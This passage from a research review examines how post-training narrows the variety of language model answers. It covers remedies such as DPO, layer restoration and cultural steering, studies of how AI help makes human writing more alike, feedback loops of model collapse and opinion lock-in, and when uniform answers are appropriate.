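On opinion questions the model had not seen, the average distance from people's answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13, nearly as low as when Jo chose the best temperature for each question. Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used surveys from the game show *Family Feud*, with questions such as what people read besides books. On unseen questions, total variation distance fell from 0.74 to 0.67, and the share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched any respondent's fell from about 30% to 20%.

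The training had severe side effects. After training on *Family Feud*, the model cut off about a third of its stories and told the one about a girl in a village more often. Its jokes became more varied but consistently lacked a punchline. The training answers were a few words long, so the model probably learned to stop early. Training on the opinion questions did not affect its stories or jokes but made it worse at multiple-choice tests of general knowledge.

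Tan and colleagues trained two small models on teachers' comments on student essays and on the curriculum's mathematics problems. The average embedding similarity fell by 21% after SFT and by 16% after DPO. One model's essay comments were then almost as varied as the teachers' by this measure, at 0.249 compared with 0.246. But across both models, the comments repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers' did, with stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?"

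Quality fell as well. Only 75% of the comments written after SFT met the standards for accuracy or relevance, and only 76% of the mathematics problems one model wrote after DPO could be solved. The trained models still wrote the same two kinds of mathematics problem 96% of the time. These results come from ordinary SFT and DPO with human examples, so they don't rule out methods that reward variety directly, such as DARLING.

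### Undoing part of post-training

Someone with access to a model's weights can also move it back towards its base version. Jang and colleagues calculated how much instruction tuning had changed each weight, then added different amounts of that change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average distance from the probabilities they had requested was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. Removing the whole change would also remove the model's training as an assistant.

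*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a more selective method that restores the original weights in only some of the model's layers. On questions with many correct answers, this made answers more varied in three model families, and almost all of them stayed correct. Restoring the same number of layers at the beginning or end of the network worked less well. The method kept its advantage when verbalized sampling was added, so a user could combine the two.

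### Steering a model towards a culture

Another method leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity as it writes. Khanuja and colleagues used the features they had found for different countries to steer Gemma 2 9B away from its American and British defaults. For each country, they took its average feature activity, subtracted the average for the other countries, and translated the difference into a vector v. At each layer, they then replaced the model's activity h with

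h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the steering.

They compared the steered answers with answers to prompts that began "I am from [country]". Two language models judged which answer reflected the culture more faithfully and which contained rarer cultural details. If the two models disagreed, the comparison counted as a tie.

| Compared with naming the country in the prompt | More faithful | Less faithful | Rarer details |
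|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 48% | 24% | 53% |
| Steering and naming the country | 55% | not reported here | 59% |

Steering worked best for countries such as Thailand, where it won 19 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost three. For Egypt, it won five and lost 11, but when the prompt also named Egypt, it won 13 and lost five.

These figures probably overstate the method's benefit. For each country, the researchers chose the weakest steering that beat the named-country prompt on cultural score, as long as the text scored at least 5 out of 10 for fluency. Choosing the steering strength by its results gives the method an advantage over one that isn't tuned this way, and a minimum fluency score of 5 allows a noticeable loss in quality.

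Khanuja and colleagues also measured how unevenly the answers resembled the 22 countries' profiles, using an index where 0 means an even split. The index fell from 0.333 with no country named to 0.115 with the country named in the prompt and 0.051 with steering alone. This is weaker evidence than the judges' comparisons, because the profiles use the same features that the steering adds.

### Is prompting enough?

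Verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity on the Tülu 3 poems, so post-training had made many alternatives unlikely without erasing them. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their reasoning test that diversity collapse can't be fixed after training, and Jiang and colleagues conclude much the same from min-p. Both conclusions are too strong, because each rests on a single intervention.

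For names, gift ideas, metaphors and other short answers, a user can get more variety by asking for a list and choosing from it, without retraining the model. This is wasteful for long texts, because the model has to write five stories for the user to read one. It also doesn't reliably produce kinds of answer that the model rarely gives, as the mathematics problems show. A teacher who wants problems that ask students to find a mistake in someone's reasoning should request them directly, and software that generates a whole worksheet could choose each problem's type at random before prompting the model.

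Most people, however, will send a plain request and take the first answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that companies could reword requests or add instructions behind the scenes, so new training isn't strictly necessary. A fixed instruction would only give everyone the same new favourite answer, so the company would have to vary the instruction, or have the model generate a hidden list, draw one answer from it and pay for the unused ones. Training with a method such as DARLING could make the first answer more varied at no extra cost per request. That makes it the more attractive long-term solution if people, not just automatic judges, find the answers different and good.

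## What do people lose when answers narrow, and when is one answer right?

Variety can mean that one person sees several options, or that different people see different ones. Let A be an answer picked at random from all the answers that users have seen, and U the user who saw it. The entropy of the answers then splits into two parts:

H(A) = H(A | U) + I(A; U)

The first part is the average variety among the answers one user sees, and the second is the variety that comes from differences between users. Suppose ten couples ask a model for baby names. If they all get the same list of ten names, the first part is 3.32 bits and the second is zero. If each couple gets a single name that no other couple gets, the first part is zero and the second is 3.32 bits. The effective number of names is ten in both cases. But couples who get the full list can choose among ten names, and several may choose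 the same one. When each couple gets a different single name, they have no choice, but no two children share a name.

### The range of facts

Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject can't easily tell what the answer has left out. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different factual claims 27 models make about the same topics. They chose 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall, and put each into 200 request templates such as "write me an essay about {topic}". The models produced 1.7 million answers.

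Llama 3.1 70B split the answers, three sentences at a time, into about 70 million claims. A smaller model then put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. The diversity score is the effective number of groups, so a claim that a model repeats in nearly every answer adds little to the score.

A sample of fixed size misses more of a diverse model's rare claims than of a repetitive model's. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage, the share of a model's claims that belong to groups already in the sample:

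C = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ the number of groups with one claim and f₂ the number with two. If 1,000 claims include 100 groups of one and 50 groups of two, coverage is about 90%. The researchers trimmed the models' samples until all the samples had the same coverage of a topic.

For comparison, they extracted claims from up to 40 of Google's top results for each topic. The search results had an average score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model, and about 940 for the typical model. Search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse than search. The press release, University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly gives 18.7% as GPT-5's shortfall.

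The gap may be larger than these figures show, because the search samples often had lower coverage than the models' samples and so missed more rare claims. Few people read 40 web pages about a topic, though, so the comparison shows what a population could learn from each source but little about what one person learns in ten minutes. The score also counts true and false claims equally.

Retrieval narrowed the gap. Adding relevant passages from the top 20 search results to the prompt raised the average score by about 656, to roughly 1,600. Small models scored about 219 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so settle on the same facts, but small models also make more mistakes, which would raise their scores too.

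Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest increases in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is the best evidence against a steady decline in diversity. Part of the rise could come from longer, more detailed answers, since trimming the samples corrects for the number of claims but not for how deeply each answer covers a subject. Readers would still benefit from the extra detail.

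Wright and colleagues, who searched from the United States, found that the gains from retrieval were larger for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gains also tended to be larger for countries whose topics returned more varied search results (correlation 0.73).

They also matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models covered the English article's claims significantly better for five of eight countries, and the local article's claims better for none. Some lean towards English was likely, because the models answered in English and the researchers chose only topics with a reasonably developed English article. Still, someone who asks in English about an event in another country will mostly get the version that English speakers have written.

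### Better stories that are more alike

People's writing can also become less varied when a model helps them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, one could request a three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five such ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

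Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness (suitability for the audience and for publication) by 9.0%. The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on a word-association test of creativity. Raters judged these people's stories up to 26.6% better written with five ideas, and about as good as those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

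The assisted stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's embedding similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea from the model and by 0.72 with up to five. Each increase is about a tenth of the range of scores among unassisted stories, so the change is real but modest, and nobody tested whether readers would notice it. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using the model but the range of stories shrinks for everyone.

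Post-training may be partly responsible. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), 38 professional writers produced 300 short essays on ten topics. They wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays it helped write. Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more similar to each other. It also reduced the share of distinct key points by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on how strictly software grouped them.

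The sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as before, so the loss came from InstructGPT's own text. The two models probably descend from different base models, as in Janus's comparison, so the feedback may not be the only cause.

Later reviews also found less diversity in ideas produced with or by AI, but the size of the difference varied widely. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People with AI help produced ideas that were 0.27 standard deviations more creative and 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity estimate comes from only six experiments from four studies, including Doshi and Hauser's, and falls to 0.66 without the most extreme experiment. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were less diverse than people's in all five datasets,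 by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations.

### Does it matter who has the idea?

If the loss comes from text the model contributes, people might avoid it by thinking of the idea first and leaving only the wording to the model. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested this with 644 native and non-native English speakers, who wrote metaphors for experiences such as sitting through their most boring class. One group worked alone, a second saw five metaphors by GPT-4o before writing, and a third wrote their own metaphor and then saw five suggested explanations of it.

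The table shows each metaphor's average similarity to the rest of its group. Lower figures mean more variety.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Suggested metaphors made the group's metaphors more alike. Suggested explanations hardly did, but GPT-4o had no part in writing the metaphors in that condition. When Dong and Yakura measured metaphor and explanation together, the group with suggested explanations had lost at least as much variety as the group with suggested metaphors. Help with explanations seems to preserve the variety of people's ideas but make the way they express them more alike.

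Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers'. When the AI suggested metaphors, the two groups no longer differed detectably, but the study was too small to show that the AI had closed the gap. Among the non-native speakers who had AI help of either kind, those who worked with the AI in their own language wrote more varied metaphors than those who used English (0.421 against 0.427). However, the difference is tiny, and the participants chose which language to use.

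Individuals again had a reason to accept the help, because suggested metaphors raised ratings of aptness and explanation for both groups, and ratings of novelty and surprise for native speakers. Dong and Yakura conclude that the help raises low ratings but not high ones. Their figures support this for non-native speakers, whose novelty ratings improved only near the bottom, but native speakers' novelty ratings rose by 7.5 points out of 100 near the bottom and by 4.5 near the top.

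Two earlier studies also suggest that how people and AI divide the work matters. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), essays and stories were less diverse when ChatGPT supplied the content. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) found no significant rise in similarity when people helped find and outline the idea. However, it compared stories only by genre, using nine categories, so it would have missed stories in the same genre that shared a plot.

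AI can help a group search more widely. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups that mixed people with Gemini 2.5 agents found good solutions faster than groups of only people or only agents. Even a repetitive model may suggest something a group would not have thought of. But if every group consults the same model, they all get the same suggestion, and the differences between groups shrink.

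Variety fell further when models replaced the people altogether. Dong and Yakura also had three models write metaphors as simulated versions of the 644 participants, using details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated group's metaphors were less varied than those of every human group, including the people who had seen GPT-4o's metaphors. The simulations' variety levelled off, and only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 exceeded that plateau, but 14% of its words at that setting were gibberish.

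### Suggestions that pull writing towards American English

A model with American defaults may also shift people's writing toward American styles. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and also wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw GPT-4o suggestions as they typed and could accept them with one key.

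The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Its first suggestion for a public figure was never the one an Indian participant ended up writing about. Indian participants still accepted more suggestions than Americans did, and the suggestions made up 53% of their text, compared with 42% for Americans.

The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. This could happen because both groups moved towards the model's style, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared essays when only one group had suggestions. Suggestions brought Indians' essays closer to those of unassisted Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' essays closer to those of unassisted Indians by 0.12. The Indians' essays moved further, but the difference is small, and the significance tests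 treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent although they come from 118 people.

The emails give clearer evidence that the change went beyond food and festivals. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer of an unassisted email as Indian or American 83% of the time. For emails written with suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60%, while always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%.

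Essays written with suggestions lost some detail. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with suggestions mentioned family gatherings, gifts, and "happiness and warmth", which would fit most festivals. The evidence that suggestions changed people's actual choices is weak. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food and none of the 24 without did, while the share who chose Christmas hardly differed (14% with suggestions, 13% without).

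### Do narrow answers narrow later models?

Padmakumar and He point out a possible feedback loop in which people publish what they write with a model, developers train the next model on it, and that model gives even narrower suggestions. The evidence for each step is of a different kind.

Researchers have used theory and laboratory experiments to study the training step, in which repeated training on synthetic text can cause model collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if developers train only on synthetic data, but keeping enough real data preserves stability. Researchers disagree about how much is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes one result in which errors do not grow without limit if developers keep the old data when they add synthetic data, and an opposing argument that this only delays collapse. *Context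 Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. A model can stop improving without becoming less varied, so this proof is weak evidence about the range of its answers.

The loop can also run through people's opinions. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, who are not the Qiu and colleagues who compared similarity scores with readers' ratings, model a group of users who consult one AI that in turn learns from them. Each user treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it already contains the user's own. If there are m users, the AI gives their views a weight of λ₁, and they give its view a weight of λ₂, each round trip multiplies the double-counted confidence by

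m × λ₁ × λ₂

When this value is above 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a belief that is almost certainly wrong, while below 1 it finds the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the value above 1. The model leaves out anyone who checks the facts elsewhere, and Qiu, He and colleagues note that people may trust a view less when it combines a very large number of other views.

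They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted another copy that could see all their views. In one run, on how people should remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the opinions began in two camps and formed one narrow cluster after 200 rounds. This shows how opinions could converge, but the agents had instructions to trust the copy they consulted to a set degree, and a hundred copies of one small model may agree more readily than a hundred people.

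To study real users, the researchers used WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations from which the Artificial Hivemind study took its requests. The diversity of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time. The timing fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a change in who used the chatbot or what they used it for. The data can't show that users' beliefs had changed, let alone that a later model learned the change.

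The best-observed link is more direct and occurs when developers deliberately train one model on another's answers. OpenAI found its models' goblins again in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and OLMo 3 Think learned from examples by two other models. Nobody has yet traced a favourite answer from a model into people's own writing and back into a later model. Wright and colleagues also found that the diversity of claims rose, which shows that, at least for facts, any such loop has so far had less effect than developers' other changes.

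### When one answer is right

Many requests call for uniform answers, although the studies so far treat lost variety as a harm. Dhingra argues that the value of variety depends on the purpose of the task and distinguishes four purposes. Factual accuracy and safety call for uniform answers, while usefulness in open-ended tasks and fair representation of different groups usually call for varied ones.

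Safety requires consistent refusals, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon for nine wordings of the request but answers the tenth still gives the user the instructions. Companies also need consistency. If a bank's chatbot gives two customers different answers about the same fee, at least one has grounds to complain, and an auditor may need to reproduce what each was told. But if a model gives everyone the same wrong answer every time, asking again won't expose the error.

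One request can have several purposes at once. Dhingra's example is a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and safe doses should be the same every time, but the answer should offer a range of treatments, such as medicines and therapy.

Uniform answers can also be wrong when a question seems to have one answer but has more. Dhingra points out that "Who was the President of the United States in 2025?" has two answers, because Joe Biden held the office until 20 January and Donald Trump held it afterwards. A model that always names the same one is consistent, but its answer is incomplete.

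The two kinds of variety from the start of this section often call for different treatment too.

| Request | Options for one user | Differences between users |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum dose of a drug | One | Only for medical reasons |
| Emergency phone number | One | By country |
| Treatments for chronic pain | Several | By the patient's condition |
| Name for a new company | Several | As many as possible |
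| A bedtime story | One at a time, new each night | Welcome |

In the first three rows, answers should not depend on chance. Two patients with the same condition should hear about the same treatments, and randomly leaving one out would raise diversity scores but harm a patient. Answers to the company name request do need random variation, which they currently lack.

Personalization makes answers differ more between users but can reduce the variety each user sees. Dhingra notes that people expect a model to stay consistent with their established preferences, but that recommendations that follow those preferences too closely can trap them in a filter bubble. Qiu, He and colleagues object to personalization as a cure for lock-in for the same reason, since it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

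A single setting for "more diversity" would therefore improve some answers and worsen others. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) proposes sorting requests by task, then measuring and encouraging only the kind of variety each task needs. AI judges given the task category agreed with people about whether answers really differed (correlation 0.93) more than measures based on embeddings (0.81) or vocabulary (0.67) did.

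Training is harder to target than prompting, because a change made for one purpose can affect all the others. Dhingra cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalize African American English, and that methods that make a model more factual can make its creative writing duller. The framework identifies such conflicts but, as Dhingra acknowledges, doesn't settle them, so someone still has to decide how much duller stories can become in exchange for fewer invented facts.
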